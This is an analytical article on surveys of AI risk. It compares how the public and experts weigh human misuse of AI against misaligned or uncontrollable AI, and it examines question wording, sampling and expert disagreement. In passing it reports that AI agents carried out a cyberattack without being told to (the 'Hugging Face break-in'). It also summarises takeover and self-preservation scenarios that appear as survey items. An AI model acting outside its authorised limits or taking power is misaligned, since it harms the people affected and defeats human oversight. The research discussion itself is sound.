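Even when many people take a danger seriously, few may choose it if they can pick only one. In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction and estimated that 4% would choose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Most of those who considered AI a plausible cause presumably thought something else was more likely.

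The result also depends on the alternative offered. When voters had to choose between AI disrupting the economy and AI falling out of human control, they leaned towards economic disruption, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. Autonomous AI came second to economic disruption in this poll and to human misuse in another. Neither result shows how it would compare with other concerns, for example AI-generated misinformation or the loss of privacy.

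Adding a middle option can change the result. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. In the Quinnipiac University Poll less than two weeks later, which also offered a slowdown, only 30% wanted companies to stop. Many people who would accept a pause probably preferred a slowdown when it was offered, since support for a halt is unlikely to have fallen so far in so short a time.

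The same problem affects Jain's claim that a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care. These voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI as one of their two most important issues. A voter who put AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, would count as not caring.

### Whether the question names a culprit

AP-NORC asked about human control of AI without saying what would happen if control failed, or who would be to blame. It interviewed 2,140 adults, and large majorities of both parties wanted the government to make human control a priority (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Some respondents were surely thinking of AI systems that escape their makers. Others may have wanted responsible people to supervise AI so that criminals couldn't abuse it, or feared that companies would let machines make decisions about loans and medical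 care. People could also do great harm with AI that remains under human control, as a dictator might.

Human control is clearly popular. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that only about half of adults gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, so respondents were not simply calling everything important. But support for human control doesn't show which danger people want it to prevent.

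Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey treated harm from AI as a single risk covering misuse, accidents and autonomous AI. It defined this harm as "intended or unintended consequences" that cause widespread harm to humans, the economy and the environment. Harm from AI was one of 15 global risks in the survey, meaning events that could seriously affect at least a tenth of the world's population. Each respondent rated five of the risks, chosen at random. The table uses the results in GovAI's questionnaire.

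| Global risk | At least 60% likely within ten years | Severe or catastrophic if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattacks | 62% | 61% |
| Large-scale terrorist attacks | 50% | 50% |
| Use of weapons of mass destruction | 33% | 69% |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 28% | 35% |

AI seems to worry people least, but the categories overlap. If terrorists used AI to shut down a country's power grid, the attack would fit three of the four rows. People who expected such an attack may have recorded their fear under terrorism or cyberattacks, which are familiar threats. The 28% for AI therefore can't be divided into fear of misuse and fear of autonomous AI, and it may leave out much of the fear of misuse.

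Naming a cause can also make people more concerned. Early in its second 2023 poll, YouGov asked about the end of the human race without suggesting a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it and 46% about AI ending it. Logically, nobody should worry more about extinction by nuclear war than about extinction by any cause, which includes nuclear war. But a specific cause is easier to picture and may remind people of something they had not considered. If naming a culprit has the same effect, a question about "terrorists using AI to make a virus" should produce more concern than one about "misuse of AI".

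### What people heard just before

YouGov wrote its second poll in response to criticism of the first. The first poll asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, then described the fears in the open letter before asking how concerned people were that AI would end the human race. Critics could reasonably suspect that this had frightened people into expressing concern.

The second poll covered the end of humanity in general before the question about a pause. It listed AI alongside eight other possible causes, from climate change to an alien invasion, and respondents could say that it was impossible for AI to end the human race. Yet the results were almost the same, with 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned in the first poll, compared with 18% and 28% in the second.

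This suggests that the earlier questions had little effect on the 46%, but YouGov changed several things at once, and the effects could have cancelled each other out. For example, leaving out the letter might have lowered concern while the new questions about extinction raised it. The questions in both polls were also about AI as a single cause, so the results can't show whether question order affects a choice between misuse and autonomous AI.

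A randomised study of news stories comes closer to that question. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and political ideology. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

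Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions, about either the catastrophic dangers of AI, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. The stories were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ more in content than in tone. All participants then judged what AI could cause. In the later experiments, they also judged how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

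The catastrophic stories led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was 0.31 points, which was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

Reading about catastrophe did not reliably reduce people's fear of immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, they thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference was just short of significance after correction. That was the best evidence for the complaint, but in the larger third experiment the effect was close to zero and in the opposite direction. Whatever they had read, people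 rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones and about equally serious.

These results suggest that worrying more about one danger need not make people worry less about another. But not all immediate harms involve human misuse. Hoes and Gilardi included biased decisions and job losses as well as misinformation, and AI can cause job losses without anyone misusing it. The experiments also measured opinions right after the reading, so they don't show how long the effects lasted.

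Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, are more critical of extinction stories. Drawing partly on a message test with 1,063 respondents, they argue that people engage more with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. The two studies are compatible, since a story can convince readers that AI is dangerous without moving them to act.

Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they were clearly more negative about AI's effect on society. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but they were asked different questions about it before and after reading, which may explain part of the change. The evidence on fear of losing control was inconclusive. The anthropomorphic wording had almost no effect and the alarming articles had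 some, so pollsters should probably worry more about the claims in their introductions than about wording that makes AI sound human.

In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation told 1,202 adults from online panels about the dangers of both human misuse and autonomous AI before asking for their views (*Americans on Artificial Intelligence*). Participants first read that "bad actors" might use powerful AI to take down energy grids or seize control of weapons. They then read that highly autonomous AI might become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and that other experts thought these concerns were exaggerated. Later they considered six remedies, in most cases after reading arguments for and against them.

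| Remedy | In favour | Main problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on publicly distributed deepfakes | 80% | Deception |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | Deception |
| Tests before AI can make important decisions about people | 79% | Errors, bias and poor security |
| Audits of such systems already in use | 78% | Errors, bias and poor security |
| Disclosure to the government of how companies trained their AI | 74% | Hidden faults and illegal data collection |
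| International treaty against lethal autonomous weapons | 74% | Attacks on civilians without a human decision |

Slightly higher support for the deepfake rules is not evidence that people feared misuse more, because the remedies don't match the two dangers in the briefing. The deepfake rules address human misuse, but not attacks on power grids. The tests concerned systems that approve loans or allocate electricity, and their description didn't mention whether an AI might escape human control. The weapons treaty comes closest to addressing autonomous AI, though an army that launches such a weapon still intends to kill someone.

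The consultation can't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind either, because all participants read the same one. It does show that many people accept opposing arguments when they judge them one at a time. The first argument for testing AI in advance convinced 83% of participants, and the first argument against it convinced 60%, so at least 43% found both convincing. If the Program for Public Consultation had presented only one of these arguments, it could have reported that a majority found it convincing, whichever one it chose.

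### One person, four answers

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that somebody will use AI in an attack that kills 10,000 people during her lifetime, and a 5% chance that humans will lose control of AI and it will then kill everyone. In the same week, four pollsters each ask her a question modelled on one of the polls above.

| Question | Her answer | How a reader might interpret it |
|---|---|---|
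| Are you more concerned about humans using AI or autonomous AI agents? | Humans, because she expects an attack | She thinks AI is only as dangerous as its users |
| How great is the risk that AI could destroy humanity? | Moderate, because 5% is a lot for something so terrible | She fears a machine takeover |
| How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | Unlikely | She dismisses the danger |
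| How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | Extremely important | She mainly wants protection from rogue AI |

All four of her answers follow from the same two estimates, even though they seem to express different views. Her first answer is the least certain because it depends on how she interprets "concerned". If she thinks about which danger is more likely, she will choose humans. If she multiplies each danger's probability by its death toll, she will get 7,000 expected deaths from the attack and about 400 million from the loss of control, so she will choose autonomous agents.

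A survey would show why the respondent gave these answers if it asked her how likely she thinks each danger is and how bad it would be, as Brauner and colleagues did in Germany.

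## What experts say when asked about misuse and misalignment

When AI researchers describe their greatest worry in their own words, they mention the misuse of AI more often than its escape from human control. AI safety specialists attribute the largest share of the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or ruins its future to misaligned AI. National security officials and forecasters, who are also experts, give different answers again.

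### AI researchers in their own words

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers to an online archive. Of these, 7,595 started the survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 completed responses. Most respondents (77%) worked at universities or research organisations.

In all, 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into provisional categories. The team refined these and sorted all the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three. The table shows the categories closest to human misuse and autonomous AI.

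| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Overuse | 3.3% |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Nearly 25% of AI researchers' answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, but these answers weren't necessarily about deliberate harm. "Overuse" included using AI where it wasn't needed, and "misuse" meant any incorrect or inappropriate use, though the team's published example was about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands". Karanam, who did most of the sorting, noted in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written for the research programme Responsible AI UK, that few people gave specific examples of misuse, which often left their meaning unclear. Probably between about 11%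 and 20% of answers concerned deliberate harm through malicious use or misuse, as did some of the answers about misinformation.

The figure for autonomous AI also depends on which categories we count. Only 3% of answers mentioned existential risk, but alignment and control, a separate category, was slightly larger. Together with advanced AI and disempowerment, they make up at most 10.4% of answers, almost the same as malicious use alone. This comparison counts autonomous AI broadly and misuse narrowly, so misuse is probably ahead, but the size of its lead depends on these choices.

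As with a forced choice, the 3% also leaves out anyone who takes extinction seriously but worries more about something else.

### Dangerous groups and badly set goals

An older survey shows how much more concern researchers express when they can rate every danger. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Of these, 1,345 rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years.

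Among respondents, 73% said that AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The scenario closest to misalignment was a powerful AI system whose goals are "not set right" causing a catastrophe. Between 30% and 71% of respondents had that level of concern about it, because every scenario exceeded 30% and this one was not among the top five, the lowest of which had 71%. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern alone, dangerous groups came fifth and badly set goals seventh.

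These scenarios, like the German statements about criminals and uncontrollable AI, describe events of different sizes. The scenario about badly set goals included a catastrophe, while the one about dangerous groups only had them making tools. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that "concern" could reflect likelihood, severity or both.

Many of the same researchers took misalignment seriously when they considered it separately. Some read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may follow instructions to the letter and still not do what people want. Of these researchers, 54% thought this was at least a very important problem, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

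### The odds of extinction

Grace and colleagues also asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They randomly gave each participant one of three questions. One asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this outcome, and the median (the middle answer) was 5%. Another asked how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause it, and the median was 10%.

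The medians make the gap between these answers look bigger than it was. Taken literally, the answers contradict each other, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. But different people answered the two questions, and people tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%. Of the 1,321 people who got the general question, 47% put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 51% of the 661 who got the question about control. Because the second share is just over half, the median for that question is 10% rather than 5%. The margin of error for the four-point difference is almost 5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

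The similar answers might mean that researchers who think AI could end humanity mostly imagine a loss of control. Or naming a cause may have made extinction easier to picture, and so raised the estimates. Researchers weren't asked how likely people were to deliberately use AI to cause extinction, so the survey can't show which danger they thought more likely to end humanity.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in the survey and complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. That is a fair criticism of the general question, but the question about control did outline a mechanism. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all, because they think forecasts hide how varied and uncertain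 researchers' views are. Katja Grace replied to critics that there should be at least one survey to find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these disagreements. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Two thirds of the participants were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

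Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field found that beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. In the first, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself if it becomes advanced enough.

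| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups had fairly similar views on whether advanced AI would try to preserve itself, but differed much more on whether people could stop it. An expert can therefore expect AI to develop unwanted drives and still consider it safe if they believe people could shut it down.

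The averages for safety researchers need particular caution. They probably come from just seven people, since each one matches a whole number divided by seven. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also taken part in the same fellowship programme in Cambridge.

Field concluded that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research. Only 21% of participants said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Among participants who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

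Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The concern may also have come first, since people who fear that AI will escape control have a good reason to read about it. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, three of which warned about technological dangers, and found no clear effect on their opinions. This result doesn't support the idea that knowledge causes concern, though a few minutes of reading can't replace years of study.

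Field did not ask participants to compare misalignment with misuse. Some who saw AI as a tool may have worried a great deal about its users. One participant wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

### How safety researchers divided the risk

The survey that comes closest to making experts choose is older. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 responses. They told participants to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then asked how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the cause:

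- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world.
- Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and people permanently lose theirs.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a war between humans, or make one much worse.
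- People intentionally misuse AI in some other way.

The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI. The fourth combines misuse with structural risk, because people deliberately use the weapons but AI helps create the conditions for war. The fifth is human misuse. Participants could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, so none stood out. The median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%. The average answers imply about 30% for war and other misuse combined, and most of the rest for scenarios outside the five.

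Misalignment may have led partly because it made up three of the six options. Someone with no opinion who divided the probability equally would have given misalignment 50% and the two human scenarios a combined 33%, close to the actual results. Few respondents can have answered that way, since 64% gave at least three of the options 10% or less. But their strong views differed and largely cancelled out in the overall results.

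The participants were unsure, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6 ("completely certain"). Since entering the field, 69% had become less convinced of the first scenario, possibly because they now thought other catastrophes would happen first. Even the group most closely associated with the fear of misaligned AI attributed about half of the risk to other causes.

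The survey also doesn't show how likely the researchers thought an existential catastrophe was. A researcher who put the chance at 1% could have divided it among the scenarios in the same way as one who put it at 50%.

### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

More recent panels have asked about a wider range of harms. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers they gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance.

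The forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Military systems came next, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The infrastructure errors would be ordinary accidents. Cyberattacks usually count as misuse, but AI agents can also carry them out without being told to, as the Hugging Face break-in showed a few weeks later.

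These answers don't necessarily apply to larger disasters. An error in a hospital's software could kill 50 people, but is very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity. The panel's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100 was 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly. The published summary doesn't divide these figures between misuse and misalignment.

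For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 international experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the group responded. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study, says the experts gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed.

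These experts seem far more pessimistic than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which saw at most a one-in-four chance of a much smaller kind of disaster by 2031. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%, though the risks surely overlap, which would lower that figure. The definition of a catastrophe was also broad, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or other serious harm, so a cyberattack might qualify without killing anyone. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions", but this doesn't mean that experts saw a one-in-five chance of millions of deaths.

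"Dangerous capabilities" was among the risks the experts expected to do the most severe harm, but it doesn't fit neatly under misuse or misalignment. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes an expert who said such capabilities are hard to predict and control, and then warned of "catastrophic misuse". This expert evidently had both dangers in mind, and both get worse as AI systems become more capable.

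People who work in national security are more likely to put misuse first. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Misuse by adversaries was among the top three threats from advanced AI to national security for 72% of them, and humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems was among the top three for 39%.

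Like many members of the public, these practitioners put misuse first but also took autonomous AI seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The survey ended on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so news of it can't explain these answers. The choice of threats also favoured misuse to some extent, since these practitioners' job is to protect a country from its adversaries.

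Leaders of the AI industry may have similar priorities. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the leaders its journalists asked in private were most worried that a malicious person might create a deadly pathogen with help from AI. The article doesn't say how many leaders the journalists asked or how they chose them, so this is weaker evidence than a survey.

### Why specialists may worry more about misalignment

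People choose their professions partly because of what they already believe. Someone convinced that misaligned AI could end humanity has a strong reason to become an AI safety researcher, while someone who worries mainly about fraud might work for a bank or the police. Safety researchers would then report more concern about misalignment in surveys than people in other professions, even if working in the field had never changed anyone's mind.

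Experts may also disagree because they expect different kinds of AI. The safety researchers in Field's study were more inclined than the academics to think that existing methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists (an average of 3.57 against 2.40). O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern among AI researchers in general. About 5% of those who thought human-level AI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Someone who expects AI to remain an assistant has little reason to fear that it will take over, but can still worry that people will misuse it.

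Specialists in catastrophic risk also tend to answer questions about the largest disasters, where misalignment may be a more plausible cause. Few terrorists or governments want to kill everyone, since that would include themselves and their supporters, but a misaligned AI system might not have that reason to hold back. A safety researcher could therefore expect misuse to cause most of the harm in the next few years and still think misalignment is more likely to cause extinction.

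Finally, specialists may know more. Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. Like Field's result, this could mean that studying the arguments makes people more worried, or that worried people are more likely to study them. Surveying the same students before and after they specialised could help separate these explanations.

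Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that shows how much estimates depend on which experts are asked. The table gives each group's median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The ranges reflect the uncertainty that comes from who happened to take part.

| Group | Median | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
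| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The gap between superforecasters and existential-risk experts is too large to be due to chance, but the three expert groups' ranges overlap. These figures cover extinction from every AI-related cause, so they show which groups worried more about AI but not whether they feared misuse or misalignment.

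### Who answers expert surveys

There is no complete list of AI experts, so researchers can't draw a random sample. Instead they invite people who wrote certain papers, members of certain organisations or people they know, and most don't reply.

| Survey | People invited | Share who took part |
|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | AI authors on an online archive | 8% started, 4% analysed |
| Field | Mostly machine-learning authors | 10% |
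| Grace and colleagues | Authors at leading AI venues | 15% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Safety and governance researchers | 56% |

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% of participants gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI, but most of the people invited did not respond. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the nonrespondents held that view, to about 91%, if all of them did. The margin of error does not account for this uncertainty, so a sample of thousands can give a false impression of precision.

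These extremes are very unlikely. Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject beforehand, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to accept. Most groups they checked responded at similar rates, and only about 10% of participants had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so the sample was evidently not full of activists. But the researchers could only check characteristics they knew about, and they could not learn people's opinions on misalignment from their conference papers.

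The direction of the bias is hard to guess. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people who consider the subject silly may not return surveys about it, which would make experts seem more worried than they are. The survey by O’Donovan and colleagues may have appealed to researchers interested in AI's social effects, who might be more likely to mention misuse or inequality. It was also available only in English, and just 8% of respondents who named a country worked in China.

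An example from Harvard University shows how large selection effects can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of people who chose to attend a talk on the subject. Before the talk, their median answer was between 40% and 60% on a question adapted from one where AI researchers' median was 5%. The wording had changed slightly and more than two years had passed, but much of the gap probably came from who chose to attend.

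## Studies that put the same questions to experts and the public

A few studies have asked AI experts and the public the same questions. In Germany, the public rated a loss of human control over AI as more likely than experts did. In the United States, voters gave higher odds than experts to outcomes such as human extinction. American voters also rated human misuse as more likely than experts did, but the German public rated it as less likely.

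Most of the experts in these studies publish or present AI research. The three main comparisons give no separate results for AI safety researchers, the group that attributes the largest share of catastrophic risk to misalignment.

### American voters and machine-learning researchers

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters about 18 ways in which advanced AI could harm society. The experts had published at one of the three top machine-learning conferences. The scenarios fell into seven classes: economic, ethical, misuse, accident, geopolitical, environmental and existential. Participants rated each scenario's likelihood in "the next decade or two", from 0% to 100%, and its impact, from negligible to catastrophic. The survey is now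 three years old and predates the AI agents of 2026, so its results show what people thought in 2023.

Voters gave higher ratings than experts overall, for both likelihood and impact. Three further results bear on misuse and autonomous AI.

| Where voters gave higher ratings than experts | Coefficient | Effect on a score of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of misuse, relative to other risks | 0.595 | Rises to 64 |
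| Likelihood of misuse, relative to other risks | 0.319 | Rises to 58 |
| Likelihood of existential risks | 0.656 | Rises to 66 |

A coefficient of zero would mean no difference between the groups. The last column assumes that the coefficients are in log-odds, the usual unit for the kind of model that the study's supplement describes. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so adding 0.595 multiplies the odds by e^0.595, or about 1.8. This raises a score of 50, which means odds of 1 to 1, to 64. A given coefficient makes less difference near the ends of the scale. For example, adding 0.656 to the log-odds of a 10% probability raises the probability only to 18%.

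"Relative to other risks" means that the groups disagreed more about misuse than about the other risks. If voters' ratings had exceeded experts' by the same amount for every risk, the first two coefficients would have been zero. The evidence is weaker for likelihood than for impact, because the margin of error for likelihood runs from about 0.03, which is close to zero, to 0.60.

The third row shows that voters also thought existential risks more likely than experts did, so the first two rows don't mean that voters were preoccupied with terrorists and neglected the danger to humanity's survival. The gap between voters and experts looks larger for existential risks (0.656) than for misuse (0.319), but that difference could be due to chance.

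The two groups broadly agreed that existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging.

### What the "existential" scenarios described

"Existential" describes how bad an outcome is, not what causes it, so we have to look at what voters read to find out whether they feared AI acting on its own.

| Scenario | Class | What happens | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
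| Terrorist attack with weapons of mass destruction | Misuse | Terrorists use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon | Terrorists |
| Terrorist attack with AI weapons | Misuse | Terrorists use AI to build cyberweapons and autonomous drones | Terrorists |
| Cyberattacks | Misuse | AI enables major attacks on civilian targets | Not specified |
| Dystopia | Existential | AI overtakes governments and imposes rules most people reject | AI |
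| Collapse of civilisation | Existential | For example, people lose control of an automated food supply and starve | Closest to an accident |
| Extinction | Existential | AI "leads to human extinction" | Not specified |

Only the dystopia scenario clearly describes AI taking power for itself. The collapse scenario is closer to an accident, or to a passive loss of control in which people hand too much over to AI. The extinction scenario would include a terrorist using AI to design a virus that kills everyone.

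The misuse class has a similar problem. Its cyberattack example, "advanced AI might infiltrate and reprogram computer systems", could describe a rogue agent as easily as a criminal's tool. The class also leaves out hostile governments, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues put information warfare and the rise of AI-powered authoritarian states under geopolitical risks.

Participants who thought an AI takeover of government would be especially damaging tended to think the same of collapse and extinction. The correlations were 0.74 and 0.66 among voters and slightly higher among experts. Participants may have imagined AI causing all three, or they may only have found all three terrible. The study's data are public, so researchers could compare the takeover scenario on its own with the two terrorist attacks.

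Neither sample was ideal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 experts and offered $50 for ten minutes' work, but only 1.5% took part. They weighted the 396 voters' answers so heavily to match the electorate that the sample had the statistical precision of about 140 voters.

### German experts and the German public

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to comparing misuse with autonomous AI. It compares how 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public rated the same 71 statements about the next ten years. The study appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*, but the public's ratings come from the researchers' earlier survey and date from 2024 or before.

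The scores again run from −100 to +100, and one step on the original six-point scale equals 40 points.

| "In 10 years, AI ..." | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |

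The experts were more certain than the public that criminals would misuse AI, and much more doubtful that it would escape control or destroy humanity. They rated criminal misuse 115 points above loss of control for likelihood, compared with a gap of 50 points among the public. If a pollster had made these experts choose between humans and autonomous AI, they would probably have chosen humans by an even wider margin than the American public did.

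Experts gave each statement only about 25 ratings, so the margin of error for a gap between experts and the public is about 28 points for likelihood and 26 for risk. The gaps in likelihood for loss of control (42 points) and the destruction of humanity (56 points) clearly exceed that margin, but none of the three gaps in risk does. The two groups may therefore have considered these events equally risky and disagreed only about how likely they were.

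The 23-point gap in likelihood ratings for criminal misuse is smaller than the general margin of error but probably real. The experts' average was 9.5 points below the maximum, and every answer other than the top one scored at least 40 points below it, so at least three quarters of the experts chose the top answer. Chance affects an average less when answers are this uniform.

Some of the disagreement may come from members of the public who were unsure. The scale had no neutral option, so someone with no idea what would happen might have picked one of the two middle answers each time. That would lower the public's score for criminal misuse and raise it for the destruction of humanity, as in the table. Brauner and colleagues also found that the public's likelihood scores varied less between statements than the experts' did, which fits this explanation. But uncertainty can't explain the public's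 score for loss of control. The experts' score was −24.2, so if the public had only been less sure, its score would have been closer to zero but still negative. It was 18.1, so people leaned towards expecting loss of control.

The expert group also included people with limited expertise. Brauner and colleagues recruited them through academic contacts and emails that invited people to forward the survey. Fewer than half called themselves experts or recognised authorities. Most of the rest said they were well informed, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge. About two thirds of the group were from Germany. The group answered in English and the public answered in German, so small differences in wording could have affected the results.

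### Newer comparisons in the United States

For Pew's much larger comparison, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for, or presented at, one of 21 conferences on subjects from AI research to ethics and policy.

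| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 35% | 20% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to think on its own within 20 years | 40% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people using AI to impersonate others | 78% | 65% |

The public again gave more worried answers than the experts, both on misuse and on the questions closer to autonomous AI. The impersonation question is clearly about misuse, but the other two don't measure fear of autonomous AI. A person could cause the major harm, and someone can expect AI to think on its own without expecting it to hurt anybody. The table also mixes questions about likelihood with questions about concern, so it can't show which danger either group ranked first.

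Counting unsure respondents made the public and experts look more alike than they were. When asked about major harm, 14% of the public and 4% of experts were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, about 41% of the public and 21% of experts thought major harm extremely or very likely.

Experts and the public differed most over jobs, with 56% of the public and 25% of experts highly concerned. Similar shares of both groups were highly concerned about bias, and slightly more experts than members of the public were highly concerned about inaccurate information (70% against 66%).

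Experts were far more optimistic than the public about AI's overall effect on the country, but people can expect great benefits and still see great risks. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao and colleagues found in a survey that 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

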